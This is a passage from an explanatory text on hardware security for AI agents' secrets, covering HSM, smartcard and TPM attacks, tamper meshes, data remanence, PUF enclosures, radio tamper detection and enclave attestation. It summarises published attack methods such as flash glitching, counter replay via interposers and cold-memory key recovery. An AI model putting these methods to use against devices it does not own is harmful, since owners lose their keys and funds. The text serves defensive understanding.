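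PIN checking had a similar weakness. The caller supplied a small table that the module used to turn encrypted account data into digits, and nobody had regarded the table as sensitive. Bond and Piotr Zieliński showed in 2003 that a dishonest programmer who could vary the table needed about 15 guesses on average to find a four-digit PIN, instead of 5,000. Jolyon Clulow had independently found similar weaknesses. The remedy is for the module to accept only approved tables. But according to Anderson, such attacks were hard to eliminate because Visa occasionally required new operations that introduced flaws into every maker's modules. Some modules now have a clean internal interface and a separate one for the industry's standards, and some banks put firewalls in front of their modules.

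Other modules had faults in their own software. Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch found code in the Luna CA3 that let an outsider introduce a key and use it to authorise the export of live keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune used a programming error in a SafeNet module to install their own firmware, which could download all the secrets and would survive a restart. The module was supposed to accept only approved firmware, but this protection depended on its software having no such errors. The maker issued corrected firmware.

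Even a flawless module can approve something its user did not intend. Anderson points out that a signing device approves whatever the attached computer sends it, which may differ from what the screen shows. Some cryptocurrency wallets combine a secure element with an ordinary chip that drives the display. Saleem Rashid showed that someone with brief access could replace the software on the ordinary chip without the secure element detecting the change.

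### Attacks on the chips themselves

The DS5002FP, a processor that Dallas Semiconductor sold for uses such as payment terminals, kept its program encrypted in ordinary memory outside the chip, because in the mid-1990s little memory would fit into a cheap protected package. The design assumed that nobody could do anything useful with a program they couldn't read. But the chip encrypted one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so an attacker could learn the encryption by trial and error. Markus Kuhn recovered the complete decrypted memory with a personal computer and less than $300 of equipment, and published the result in 1998. Dallas's later DS5250 encrypts eight bytes together, which makes this infeasible. In 2017, Sergei Skorobogatov used a related method to defeat the memory encryption of a chip used in cars.

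Chips that keep everything inside are harder to attack. In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had broken an Infineon chip from the SLE 66 family, which included TPMs. The work took about six months and required specialised laboratory equipment. The chip stored its data encrypted behind a protective mesh, but its processor needed the data unencrypted, and Tarnovsky got past the mesh and read it there. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, and that it required too much skill to put many users at risk. The newer SLE 78 family keeps data encrypted even inside the processor.

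In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that would keep a skilled and determined attacker out of a smartcard. By 2007 he thought an attacker could expect a delay of a year and a cost of more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2019 he thought attackers were catching up, because security chips had stopped shrinking while laboratory equipment kept improving. Reverse-engineering firms in China charged about 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard of 100,000 gates. The ProASIC3, a chip on which Anderson had consulted, had defences against every attack then known, but a few years later Skorobogatov read its keys from the faint light that its transistors give off.

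Spending $30,000 to destroy or clone one card may be worthwhile if every card contains the same secret, as pay-television cards often did. It is seldom worthwhile for a bank card, which gives access to only one account.

### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a device's power use, timing or radio emissions, that depends on the secrets the device is processing. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract keys from measurements of power consumption. All the smartcards then on the market were highly vulnerable, and the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures.

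*TPM-FAIL* (2020), by Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar, Thomas Eisenbarth and Nadia Heninger, found that the time Intel's firmware TPM and a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics took to sign a message varied slightly with a secret number. The researchers recovered signing keys from the Intel version in 4 to 20 minutes from the same computer, and in about five hours across a network. Intel issued new firmware, and STMicroelectronics issued a corrected chip.

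In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, an attack on Infineon's SLE 78 family of chips, which keep data encrypted inside the processor. The time taken by one step in Infineon's digital signature library depended on a secret number, and Roche could measure that time through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A few minutes of measurement with about $11,000 worth of equipment provided enough data to work out the private key afterwards. The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. An attacker would have to open its casing to take the measurements.

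The library's timing depended on its secrets, contrary to what had been assumed. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certifications. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, rated it moderate. Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware 5.7, but users cannot update the firmware of older keys, so they have to replace the device to remove the flaw. Infineon prepared a corrected library.

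### Counters outside the seal

Short PINs are safe only if the device limits the number of guesses, so it needs a counter that nobody can turn back. The iPhone 5c kept its encrypted data in a separate memory chip. In 2016 the director of the FBI, James Comey, said that the bureau could not unlock a phone of this type without Apple's help. Within months Skorobogatov had shown that an attacker could copy the memory chip, make a few guesses, and restore the old contents together with the old count. The encryption held, but this was the replay problem again, because the phone could not distinguish an old copy of its data from the current one.

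PCs have moved towards the same weakness. A TPM on a separate chip communicates over exposed wires, and attackers have read disk keys from them. Many PCs therefore use firmware TPMs, which avoid exposed wires by running inside the main processor's package. But a firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it stores its encrypted state, including the count of wrong guesses, in a flash chip on the circuit board. To detect old copies of this state, newer PCs use replay-protected monotonic counters, which are numbers in the flash chip that should only go up. The processor and the flash chip use a shared secret key to authenticate messages about the counter.

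In November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues published *Hello Again*, the first practical security analysis of these counters. They wrote an old copy of the flash contents back to nine computers. Seven detected it, including three Intel machines that lack the counters and apparently rely on a timer-based count instead. The other two, AMD desktops without the counters, accepted the old copy, which returned the number of wrong guesses to its earlier value.

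The computers with counters failed under closer attack, for different reasons. AMD's controller sends the flash chip a command to raise the counter but does not check that the number went up. An attacker who places an interposer (a small board) between the processor and the flash chip can block the command without the processor noticing. Intel's controller does check, but when Werling and colleagues disturbed the power supply of Winbond flash chips, the chips revealed the key that authenticates the counter, usually within about a second. Intel's controller derives the same key at every start, so the attacker needs to obtain it only once.

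Werling and colleagues tested both weaknesses by automating PIN entry on laptops. Microsoft documents a limit of one guess every ten minutes once the TPM has locked, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs for Windows Hello, the Windows login system, would take 69 days. On an AMD laptop, the team managed 4.14 guesses a minute, which would cover all of them in 40 hours. On an Intel laptop, they reached 34.1 guesses a minute against the PIN that BitLocker can require before Windows starts. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 20 days instead of 19 years. These totals are extrapolated from runs of 236 guesses that ended at a PIN the researchers had set, but nothing in the attack would slow it down over a longer run. The attacker has to keep the computer for the whole time and remove its flash chip.

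Wilhelm also wanted to store records outside the seal, with a digest inside it to detect old versions. On these PCs, however, the reference value is in a chip that the attacker can reach. An agent that enforces a daily spending limit with a counter in such a chip would have the same problem.

When the paper appeared, no maker had committed to fixing the causes. Winbond was evaluating the problem and might redesign its chip. AMD had passed the report on for internal review. Werling and colleagues believe that new firmware could make AMD's controller check the counter. Intel classed its repeated key as a weakness, not a vulnerability, because the repetition helps only someone who already has the key from Winbond's chip. The researchers agree, but suggest that Intel return to its older timer-based protection on affected machines. AMD's processors do not seem to have that option.

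Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate and promised to raise its recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six. At the measured speed, this lengthens the search from 40 hours to 168 days. Raising the BitLocker PIN from six digits to eight would lengthen that search from 20 days to six years.

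## How does a device notice tampering and destroy its secrets?

Mechanical cipher machines kept their secret key in their settings, such as the positions of their wheels. An operator who feared capture turned every setting to a fixed, meaningless value, such as zero, or the letter O on machines marked with letters. This was the original form of zeroisation. Some machines had a button or lever that reset every setting in one step. Operators typically also cleared the settings at the end of a session.

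People had to destroy secrets by hand before machines could erase them. *Tamper Resistance* mentions weighted naval codebooks, which sank when sailors threw them overboard, and Russian code pads printed on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. One American wartime cipher machine came with thermite charges. These methods worked only if somebody had time to use them, and surprise attacks often captured the keys intact. Designers therefore built cipher machines that erased their settings when anyone opened the case, and early electronic devices copied the idea.

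A strong box is no substitute for erasing the secrets inside it. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites a 1973 lecture in which David Boak of the US National Security Agency said that the best safes withstand an expert using brute force for only several minutes. Since then, the hardness of steel has not kept pace with the rapid advances in electronics.

### From lid switches to meshes

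Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, which are small computers in strong metal cases. Early modules held the keys in static RAM, which loses its contents without power, and the power supply ran through switches on the lid. Opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Maintenance crews did this whenever they changed the batteries, and bank staff then reloaded the keys.

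Lid switches don't detect an attacker who cuts through the side of the case. Makers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable these on one visit and steal the keys on the next. By about 2000 the better modules kept the batteries outside a sealed core, so the engineer had no reason to open the core. Makers set the core in hard epoxy resin, but patient attackers could still scrape the resin away without damaging the electronics underneath.

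The most expensive modules therefore have a mesh, a pattern of fine conductors that covers the whole core. A circuit inside measures the mesh continuously and raises an alarm if a conductor breaks, touches another or changes its resistance. An IBM prototype of the mid-1980s had thin wire wound loosely around the device and embedded in epoxy. The wire was meant to break if anyone removed the resin. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov defeated protection of this kind in the Vasco Digipass 270, exposing the working, battery-powered chip inside. The IBM 4758 has a better mesh, with four overlapping zigzag patterns in a plastic sheet. The resin around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so an attacker has trouble finding the conductors.

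Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Cold and radiation can preserve the contents of memory, and an abnormal supply voltage can make a chip misbehave, as it did with the Winbond flash chips that revealed their key.

The sensors have to work while the device is unplugged, so a battery powers them and the key memory from the day the device leaves the factory. If the battery runs out, the keys are deliberately lost, because someone could have tampered with the device while its sensors were off. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity.

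Smartcards have no battery, so they cannot react to tampering while unpowered. In 1995 STMicroelectronics began covering its card chips with a mesh. The chip checks the mesh when it powers up and overwrites its keys if it finds a break. According to *Tamper Resistance*, an unpowered mesh is straightforward to get past with a focused ion beam workstation, a laboratory tool that rents for about $100 an hour.

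### Why devices erase one small key

A device has little time to erase its secrets after it detects tampering. Overwriting a terabyte of storage at one gigabyte a second takes almost 17 minutes, so an intruder who cuts the power after ten seconds keeps nearly all the data. Flash memory is also hard to erase reliably. In 2005 Skorobogatov recovered data from the flash memory of microcontrollers after it had been erased several times.

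Devices such as the IBM 4758 avoid both problems by encrypting everything outside the small memory that they erase. The root key in that memory, which unlocks all the other keys, is often only 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so a circuit can overwrite it almost instantly.

This works only if no other copy of the key exists. The Sanctuary team already worried about stray copies, but a running program may also leave behind decrypted data, or intermediate results from which someone could work out the key. The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, may remove a command to overwrite a key because the program never reads that memory again. Programmers have to find and prevent such cases one by one.

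The wipe succeeds only if detection, alarm and erasure together take less time than the intruder needs to reach the key after the first detectable disturbance. Designers can therefore speed up the electronics or slow down the intruder. The resin and the metal case help mainly by slowing the intruder.

### Secrets that survive in memory

Cutting the power is the simplest way to erase static RAM, but the bits do not disappear at once, an effect called data remanence that lasts longer in the cold. *Chilled Memory Attacks* (2008), a blog post, reports Peter Gutmann's 1996 suggestion that memory could keep its data for weeks at −60 °C or lower, whereas 140 °C destroys the data rapidly.

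By the 1980s engineers knew that static RAM could keep its contents for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Many devices therefore treat anything below −20 °C as tampering and erase their keys. Skorobogatov measured newer chips in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (2002) and found that this rule of thumb no longer held. His summary of the experiments, *Hardware Security*, gives retention times of up to 10 hours, depending on the temperature. The maker of a security device can't solve the problem by choosing a better chip once, because the same make may pass a remanence test one year and fail it the next. Chip makers have no reason to keep this property constant, since most of their customers don't care about it.

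More recently, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, found that static RAM kept almost 100% of its data for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. That is far less than 10 hours, but long enough for data to survive a brief power cut.

Dynamic RAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, can keep its contents even longer. At about −50 °C it typically loses fewer than 1% of its bits in ten minutes without power. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues used this effect to recover encryption keys from PCs. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes Volt Boot, an attack that recovers secrets from memory inside the processor chip without relying on cold. Modern chips supply their parts through separate power networks, so on-chip memory does not necessarily lose its contents when the rest of the chip does.

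Memory can also retain a secret that it has stored for a long time. One security module had used the same master keys for some years. When it was switched on again, about 90% of the relevant bits took the values of the old keys, which was enough to recover them. Ionising radiation can have a similar effect.

A device can actively overwrite its keys instead of only cutting the power, and it can regularly invert the stored bits so that no memory cell holds the same value for years. A brief, controlled disturbance of the supply voltage can shorten data retention in a chip's built-in static RAM from seconds to microseconds, at almost no cost. According to Skorobogatov, the usual approach is to put the device in an enclosure with temperature and intrusion sensors, which gives it enough time to wipe its secrets safely.

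### Payment terminals with a gap in the protection

A device can have good tamper sensors and still leave a secret outside the area they protect. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge examined two widely used, certified payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Staat and colleagues report that the Cambridge team got past the terminals' tamper sensors with needle probes and obtained card details and PINs.

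Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but the communication between the customer's card and the terminal was not protected well enough. Sensors that guard the terminal's own keys do little to stop an attacker from reading the card details and PIN on their way in. The attack was cheap and needed only basic technical skill. The terminals had passed their evaluations, and the Cambridge team concluded that the certification process was also unsatisfactory.

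An agent's owner should therefore ask where the agent's secrets travel as well as where the device stores them. If an agent's payment key is inside a sealed core but its instructions arrive over an exposed wire, the mesh protects the key but not the instructions.

### Enclosures that act as the key

The battery is a weakness of conventional designs because it limits the life of the device and must work without interruption, even in a warehouse. With an enclosure based on a physical unclonable function (PUF), the device computes its root key from the enclosure each time it starts. It needs no battery while it is off, because there is then no root key to erase.

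Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, studied a foil about 0.3 millimetres thick that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 0.1 millimetres wide. Where the electrodes cross, they store small amounts of charge, which vary slightly from foil to foil because of manufacturing differences. A circuit inside measures 128 differences between these amounts in about 50 milliseconds and turns them into a key. If someone drills through the foil, some of the values change and the device computes the wrong key.

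The values also change a little with temperature and noise, so the device has to correct small errors. As a toy example, suppose the foil gives the three digits 7, 3 and 8, and the secret is the digit 4. In the factory, the device subtracts each foil digit from 4, adding 10 if the result is negative. It stores the results, 7, 1 and 6, which need not be secret. Later the foil is warmer and gives 7, 4 and 8. The device adds the stored digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 4, 5 and 4. The majority is 4, so the device recovers its secret. After drilling, the foil might give 2, 9 and 8. The results are then 9, 0 and 4, which have no majority, and the device fails to start.

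The toy example also has a serious flaw. An intruder who knew that only the last foil digit was undamaged could add it to its stored partner and get 4. A code that repeats the secret often enough to correct errors may also let an intruder reconstruct the secret from the undamaged part of the foil. Garb and colleagues call this a dilemma and address it with a wiretap code, which comes from research on sending messages past an eavesdropper whose reception is worse than the intended receiver's. Here the legitimate device has to cope only with noise and temperature, while the intruder also has to cope with the damage from the drill. The code mixes in enough randomness that the intruder's poorer reading should reveal almost nothing.

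Garb and colleagues analysed measurements from 115 foil covers of a related design. Heating from 0 to 60 °C widened the spread of the values by 207 units, while a drilling attack widened it by 787, a large enough difference to distinguish the two. In simulations, the code gave a 306-bit secret with 100 bits of security, so an intruder would need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. The work covers holes of 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres. Lasers can make smaller holes, against which the design relies on a thick casing and on standard probing needles being too large to fit. Garb and colleagues also note that some commercial modules have to work at up to 100 °C, well above the 60 °C limit of their data.

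Maringer and Hiller (2025) lowered the 100-bit estimate in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*. Garb and colleagues had based that estimate on how often an intruder's decoder would get each part of the secret wrong. Maringer and Hiller instead counted the values the drill destroys, which came to 23 of 128 in the example they examined. Each value provides three bits, so the intruder is missing only 23 × 3 = 69 bits and can read the rest. A search of 2⁶⁹ possibilities is about two billion times shorter than one of 2¹⁰⁰. Information leaking through the stored correction data would shorten the intruder's search further.

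Maringer and Hiller calculated that a foil of this type needs at least 389 values for 100 bits of security and 459 for 128 bits, if the stored data is to leak nothing. A foil that meets these minimums is not necessarily secure. In their analysis, about 1,400 values are enough for 128 bits, even against a stronger intruder who can also measure the undamaged parts of the foil perfectly. They think finer electrodes could provide the number required. They assumed that one hole destroys 18% of the values. If a smaller hole destroyed only 10%, the minimum for 128 bits would rise from 459 to 850.

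The foil also needs an alarm while the device is running, because the key is then in memory and changing the foil does not remove it. The design therefore includes faster tamper detection for this period.

### Anti-Tamper Radio

Foils suit a single circuit board but are hard to extend to a whole server, such as one full of AI chips. Staat and colleagues proposed using radio waves instead. Two antennas inside a metal case send and receive signals at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. The waves bounce around the interior, and the signal strength received at each frequency depends on everything in the case. The device records this pattern in a trusted place and then keeps comparing it with new measurements.

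If *a* is the strength at one frequency now and *b* is the recorded strength, the deviation is

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This is 0 when the two are equal, 0.2 when one is twice the other, and close to 1 when they are very different. The device averages *d* over all frequencies and erases its keys when the average passes a threshold.

In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected needles only 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. In a harder test on a running server, a robot spent ten days lowering a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into the case at 117 positions, while the processors alternated between idling and full load. Before the test, the researchers had discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal operation. With the threshold set so that no normal measurement caused an alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions.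 A version with radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

The 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could have used another 53 holes, but most were where the radio signal was too weak to detect a needle. The holes were there before the test began, so nobody had to drill into a live server, and the measuring equipment was outside the case. Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles and did not try to read any circuit. They suspected that an attacker would be harder to detect when working close to the walls or using tools that radio waves pass through. They also did not test the cold, damp and shocks that a server might be exposed to during shipping.

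They assumed that nobody could calculate how a particular intrusion would change the pattern. Four years later, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, dropped that assumption. An attacker with an exact replica of the computer could learn the effect and transmit a signal that cancels it. They propose a panel inside the case with 64 small reflectors, each of which the device can switch between two states. As long as the attacker doesn't know the current setting, the cancelling signal will be wrong. In simulations based on measurements from a desktop computer, a 0.3-millimetre needle then escaped detection less than 10% of the time at the frequencies where the panel had most effect.

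The panel also let the system use a much narrower band of frequencies, which matters because regulators restrict who may transmit on which frequencies. With the full 7 GHz, the system detected the needle at all 250 positions, but with 20 MHz and no tuning of the panel, it missed the needle at 77.2% of them.

### Modules that spin

In Götte and Scheuermann's inertial hardware security module, a coarse, cheap mesh spins quickly around a stationary computer. An attacker has to either work on the mesh while it moves or stop it, and a sensor on the mesh detects any slowing.

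The sensor is a type of accelerometer made for cars. A point at distance *r* from the axis, turning at angular speed *ω*, accelerates towards the axis at *ω²r*. At 500 revolutions a minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, this is about 28 times the acceleration of gravity. Because the acceleration depends on the square of the speed, a 1% drop in speed reduces the reading by about 2%. In what Götte and Scheuermann call the swivel chair attack, a person tries to spin along with the device. Half a metre from the axis, that person would have to withstand about 140 times gravity.

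The accelerometer is on the spinning part because magnetic and optical speed sensors are vulnerable to outside interference. A sensor in the motor might also keep reporting normal speed after someone separated the mesh from the motor.

Götte and Scheuermann's prototype shows that a university electronics laboratory can build such a device from ordinary parts. They used it to test the transfer of power and data to the spinning part and to measure how well the accelerometer tracks the rotation, but their argument that the device is secure rests on analysis. The weakest point is the shaft, where the mesh barely moves however fast it spins. They leave its protection to a production design, which could add sensors there or turn the mesh in a more complicated way so that no axis stays fixed. Spinning also requires constant power and wears out the bearings, although the accelerometer may be able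 to provide warning of the wear.

### False alarms and deliberate triggering

Every threshold is a compromise between missing attacks and destroying an honest user's keys. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured this compromise with a computer fan. When they set the threshold with the fan off and then switched the fan on, the system flagged about 83% of the measurements without tampering as tampering. Raising the threshold to allow for the fan stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needles. When they instead kept the original threshold and tuned the reflecting panel to ignore the fan, false alarms fell to 2.4% and the system missed 20% of the needles.

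Even a 2.4% false alarm rate would be far too high for a device that measures several times a second and erases its keys at the first alarm. Resetting the threshold with the fan running removed these false alarms, but the system then missed 22.8% of the needles. The researchers had set the threshold at the largest deviation they saw without tampering, which guaranteed no false alarms in those measurements. The result therefore doesn't show how often a device would raise one over several years.

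Temperature is the worst cause of false alarms, according to *Tamper Resistance*. An aircraft hold can be as cold as −40 °C, so a module that erases itself at −20 °C may arrive useless. Anderson's group bought some modules on eBay, and they were dead on arrival. Military equipment has to work between −55 and 155 °C, which leaves little room for a temperature alarm. Some of it destroys its memory chips with a thermite charge in a sealed steel can, so a false alarm also destroys hardware.

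Some newer designs let the owner start again after a false alarm. The owner can record a new reference pattern for the Anti-Tamper Radio, and can choose a new secret for the foil after transport. But anyone allowed to do this could also approve a device that has already been altered, so the reset has to happen in a trusted place.

An attacker who only wants to disable the device can trigger the erasure on purpose, and may need nothing more than a cold spray or a hammer. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio triggers the erasure and conclude that the attacker gains nothing, but that is true only of an attacker who wants the keys. Sealed hardware does not guarantee availability in any case, but erasure makes the loss permanent.

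A false alarm does the most harm when no other copy of the secret exists. If an AI agent holds the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a single false alarm loses the money for good. The owner can keep a backup elsewhere, which then needs its own protection, or divide the backup among several parties, as Wilhelm suggested for the keys of his sealed computers. A staged response like that of Szabo's proplets would make needless erasure rarer, but it would also give a careful intruder more time.

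### What erasure protects in a captured drone

Iranian forces captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel drone on 4 December 2011. *Dronecrypt* (2019), a paper on encryption for small drones, mentions a strong theory that they did so by attacking its navigation system. If so, they didn't need to break into the drone to bring it down, and a mesh would have detected nothing until someone opened the case.

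*Security for Autonomous and Unmanned Devices* (Strand and Wiik, 2022) surveys the literature on protecting such devices against skilled and motivated opponents, and finds that much of it lacks rigour and maturity. Cryptography can protect a drone's messages, but the survey concludes that tamper protection is crucial for the data on board and for the keys that protect the messages. Strand and Wiik do not require this protection to last forever. If it prevents the captor from controlling the drone immediately after capture, the owner can use cryptography to secure the rest of the network.

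*Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes a scheme for drone communication that doesn't erase secrets on capture. Each drone derives its secret from a PUF inside a chip. Breaking into the chip destroys the PUF, but a captor who leaves the chip intact can run the PUF and recover the secret. With the foil enclosure, by contrast, the captor has to get through the foil to reach anything useful. Each drone has its own secret, so capturing one doesn't expose the others. The captor can pose as the captured drone until the ground station learns of the capture and tells the other drones to reject it. Erasing the secret at the moment of capture would prevent the impersonation.

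Erasure also protects anything else the drone stores in encrypted form, but the captor can still study the airframe, cameras and radio hardware.

The hardest decision is when to erase. Defense Advancement's *Safeguarding Mission-Critical UAV Data Using VECTOR Autopilot Memory Erasure* describes autopilots from UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía that automatically delete sensitive data under preset conditions. Operators can switch the function on or off for each mission. If a lost radio link triggers erasure, an enemy can cause it by jamming, and a drone that deletes its route in flight may not find its way home. If erasure is delayed until the drone hits the ground, the battery and the erasing circuit have to survive the crash.

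## How can someone far away check which program is running?

Few owners can send a sealed module everywhere an agent has to run, and most rent servers from cloud companies instead. Processor makers have therefore built a form of sealed hardware, the enclave, into ordinary server processors. An enclave is an isolated region that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. Because the owner never sees the machine, the hardware must also provide remote attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave has loaded.

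### What the boundary encloses

A cloud server usually runs many customers' virtual machines at once. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor shares the physical server among them, and it can normally read and change everything inside each one. With enclaves, the hypervisor still controls when a customer's program runs and how much memory it gets, but the hardware blocks its access to the contents of that memory.

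Intel's SGX isolates only part of one application, called an enclave. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, explain that outside software can enter an enclave only at fixed points and cannot modify the code inside. The owner has little code to trust, but developers have to write or adapt their program for the enclave. Intel's newer TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA isolate a whole virtual machine instead. Existing programs run there unchanged, but the owner has to trust a complete operating system inside the virtual machine.

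Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of chips, which works only alongside an enclave on the server's main processor and encrypts the commands and data that pass between that processor and the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Hopper's H100 leaves the GPU's own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unprotected, and the later Blackwell generation encrypts both. *CloakLM* (2026) says instead that both generations encrypt the links and neither encrypts the memory, where hardware controls only who may read it. Outsiders have trouble settling such questions because NVIDIA's design is closed, a difficulty that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) raises about the H100.

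| Type | What it encloses | What its attestation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | The enclave's initial code and data |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its initial state, plus software recorded as it loads later |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its initial state |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Its initial state, plus software recorded as it loads later |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | A GPU attached to an enclave on the main processor | The GPU, in a report that accompanies the main processor's |

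The protection causes a small slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same server with the protection on and off. A large language model generated text about 1.5% more slowly on four protected GPUs and about 3% more slowly on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, and poorly configured software slowed by 30 to 40%. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

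### How memory encryption works

Data must be unencrypted inside the processor chip, because the processor computes on it there. The circuit at the edge of the chip that exchanges data with the memory does the encryption. In SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor cannot read the key. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a slowdown of about 4% on a general processor benchmark and 2% on a Java server benchmark.

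The encryption also depends on the memory address, so a host gains little by copying an encrypted block from one place to another. But it does not depend on time, so if a trading agent stores either "buy" or "hold" at a certain address, each word always has the same encrypted form there. A host that watches the address can see when the decision changes and when it changes back. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a remedy: current AMD processors can also hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor. An owner can require this feature for the virtual machine to start.

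Encryption alone doesn't prevent the host from putting old data back. Suppose an agent has recorded that it has spent $90 of a $100 limit, and the host has an encrypted copy of that memory page from when the figure was $0. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each physical page and the address where the page belongs. The processor checks the table before any software writes to a page, so the host cannot write the old copy over the new one.

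The host also decides which physical page each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to, so it might substitute a different page. The hardware marks every newly assigned page as not yet accepted, and the virtual machine gets an error when it tries to read one. A correctly written virtual machine accepts each address only once, so it can recognise the error as an attack and stop. The design is meant to ensure that a virtual machine reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error (AMD white paper, 2020).

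These measures target hostile software. AMD's design protects the data on memory chips that a thief removes and analyses, but it does not cover attacks on the memory wiring while the machine runs. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, explains that current enclaves, including the latest SGX, traded some protection against physical tampering with memory for speed. The original SGX checked that nobody had replaced its memory contents with an older version.

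The exclusion is odd because, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also keeps the hardware. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company when it runs the hypervisor, but relies on it to look after the machine. An enclave has no mesh around it and no battery-powered alarm, and researchers have since broken enclaves with the kind of physical attack that the makers excluded. An enclave therefore suits an agent in a well-guarded data centre much better than one on a dishonest merchant's premises or in a captured drone.

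### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an owner wants to give a wallet's private key to a trading agent that runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine on a rented server. The owner needs to find out what is running there before sending the key.

The owner first sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The virtual machine generates a new key pair and hashes the public key together with the random number. It then asks the Secure Processor for an attestation report and supplies the hash for the report's 64-byte field, which can hold any data the virtual machine chooses. The request travels through an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read. The random number shows that the report is new. Without the public key in the hash, the host could forward a genuine report with its own public key, and the owner would encrypt the wallet key for the host.

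The report also contains the measurement, which the Secure Processor computed when the virtual machine started. The hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's initial contents, which therefore should not include any secrets. The Secure Processor adds them to a running hash one page at a time, much as a TPM does:

new digest = H(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, access permissions)

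H is the hash function SHA-384. The same pages in a different order, or at different addresses, give a different result. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the core of the operating system with its start-up files and settings, and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover programs that the virtual machine later loads from a disk or the network. An owner can extend the check to a disk by putting a hash of its expected contents in the measured start-up code, which checks the real disk against that hash.

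The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret AMD fused into the chip during manufacture and from the version numbers of the chip's current firmware. Suppose version 7 of the firmware has a security hole and version 8 repairs it. A chip that still runs version 7 cannot compute the key for version 8, so it can't sign a report as if it had been repaired. IBM's 4758 dealt with a similar problem by creating a new key whenever a layer of its software changed.

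The owner must next check that the signing key belongs to a genuine AMD chip. AMD runs an online service that supplies a certificate for this chip and firmware version. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. The owner should already hold a trusted copy of the root key, because someone who controls the network could otherwise supply a false root key with a consistent chain of certificates beneath it. The owner also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.

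A valid chain shows only that a genuine chip signed the report, so the owner still has to check the contents. The hash must match the random number and the public key, the firmware must be recent enough, and debug mode, which would let the host look inside, must be off. The measurement must also match the software the owner intended to run. The owner calculates the expected value in advance from the same files, which must be identical to the last byte. A compiler that writes the time of day into a program, for example, will change the measurement. An owner who doesn't want the wrong software to start at all can give the host a signed block with the expected measurement, and the Secure Processor then refuses to complete a launch that does not match.

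The owner completes all these checks before encrypting the wallet key with the virtual machine's public key and sending it. A key server can do all of this automatically, for instance when releasing the key for a virtual machine's encrypted disk. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) measured about 188 milliseconds for an end-to-end attestation in *CVM-Store*, a storage system for such machines.

Other makers use the same sequence with different parts. On TDX, one Intel enclave signs the report, and a second certifies the first one's key, using a key covered by Intel's certificate. An owner who also uses a confidential NVIDIA GPU has to check the GPU's report as well as the main processor's. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that when a customer rents a few of the GPUs in a Blackwell server, the evidence does not yet cover the software that manages the switches between the GPUs, or the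 routes it has set up.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

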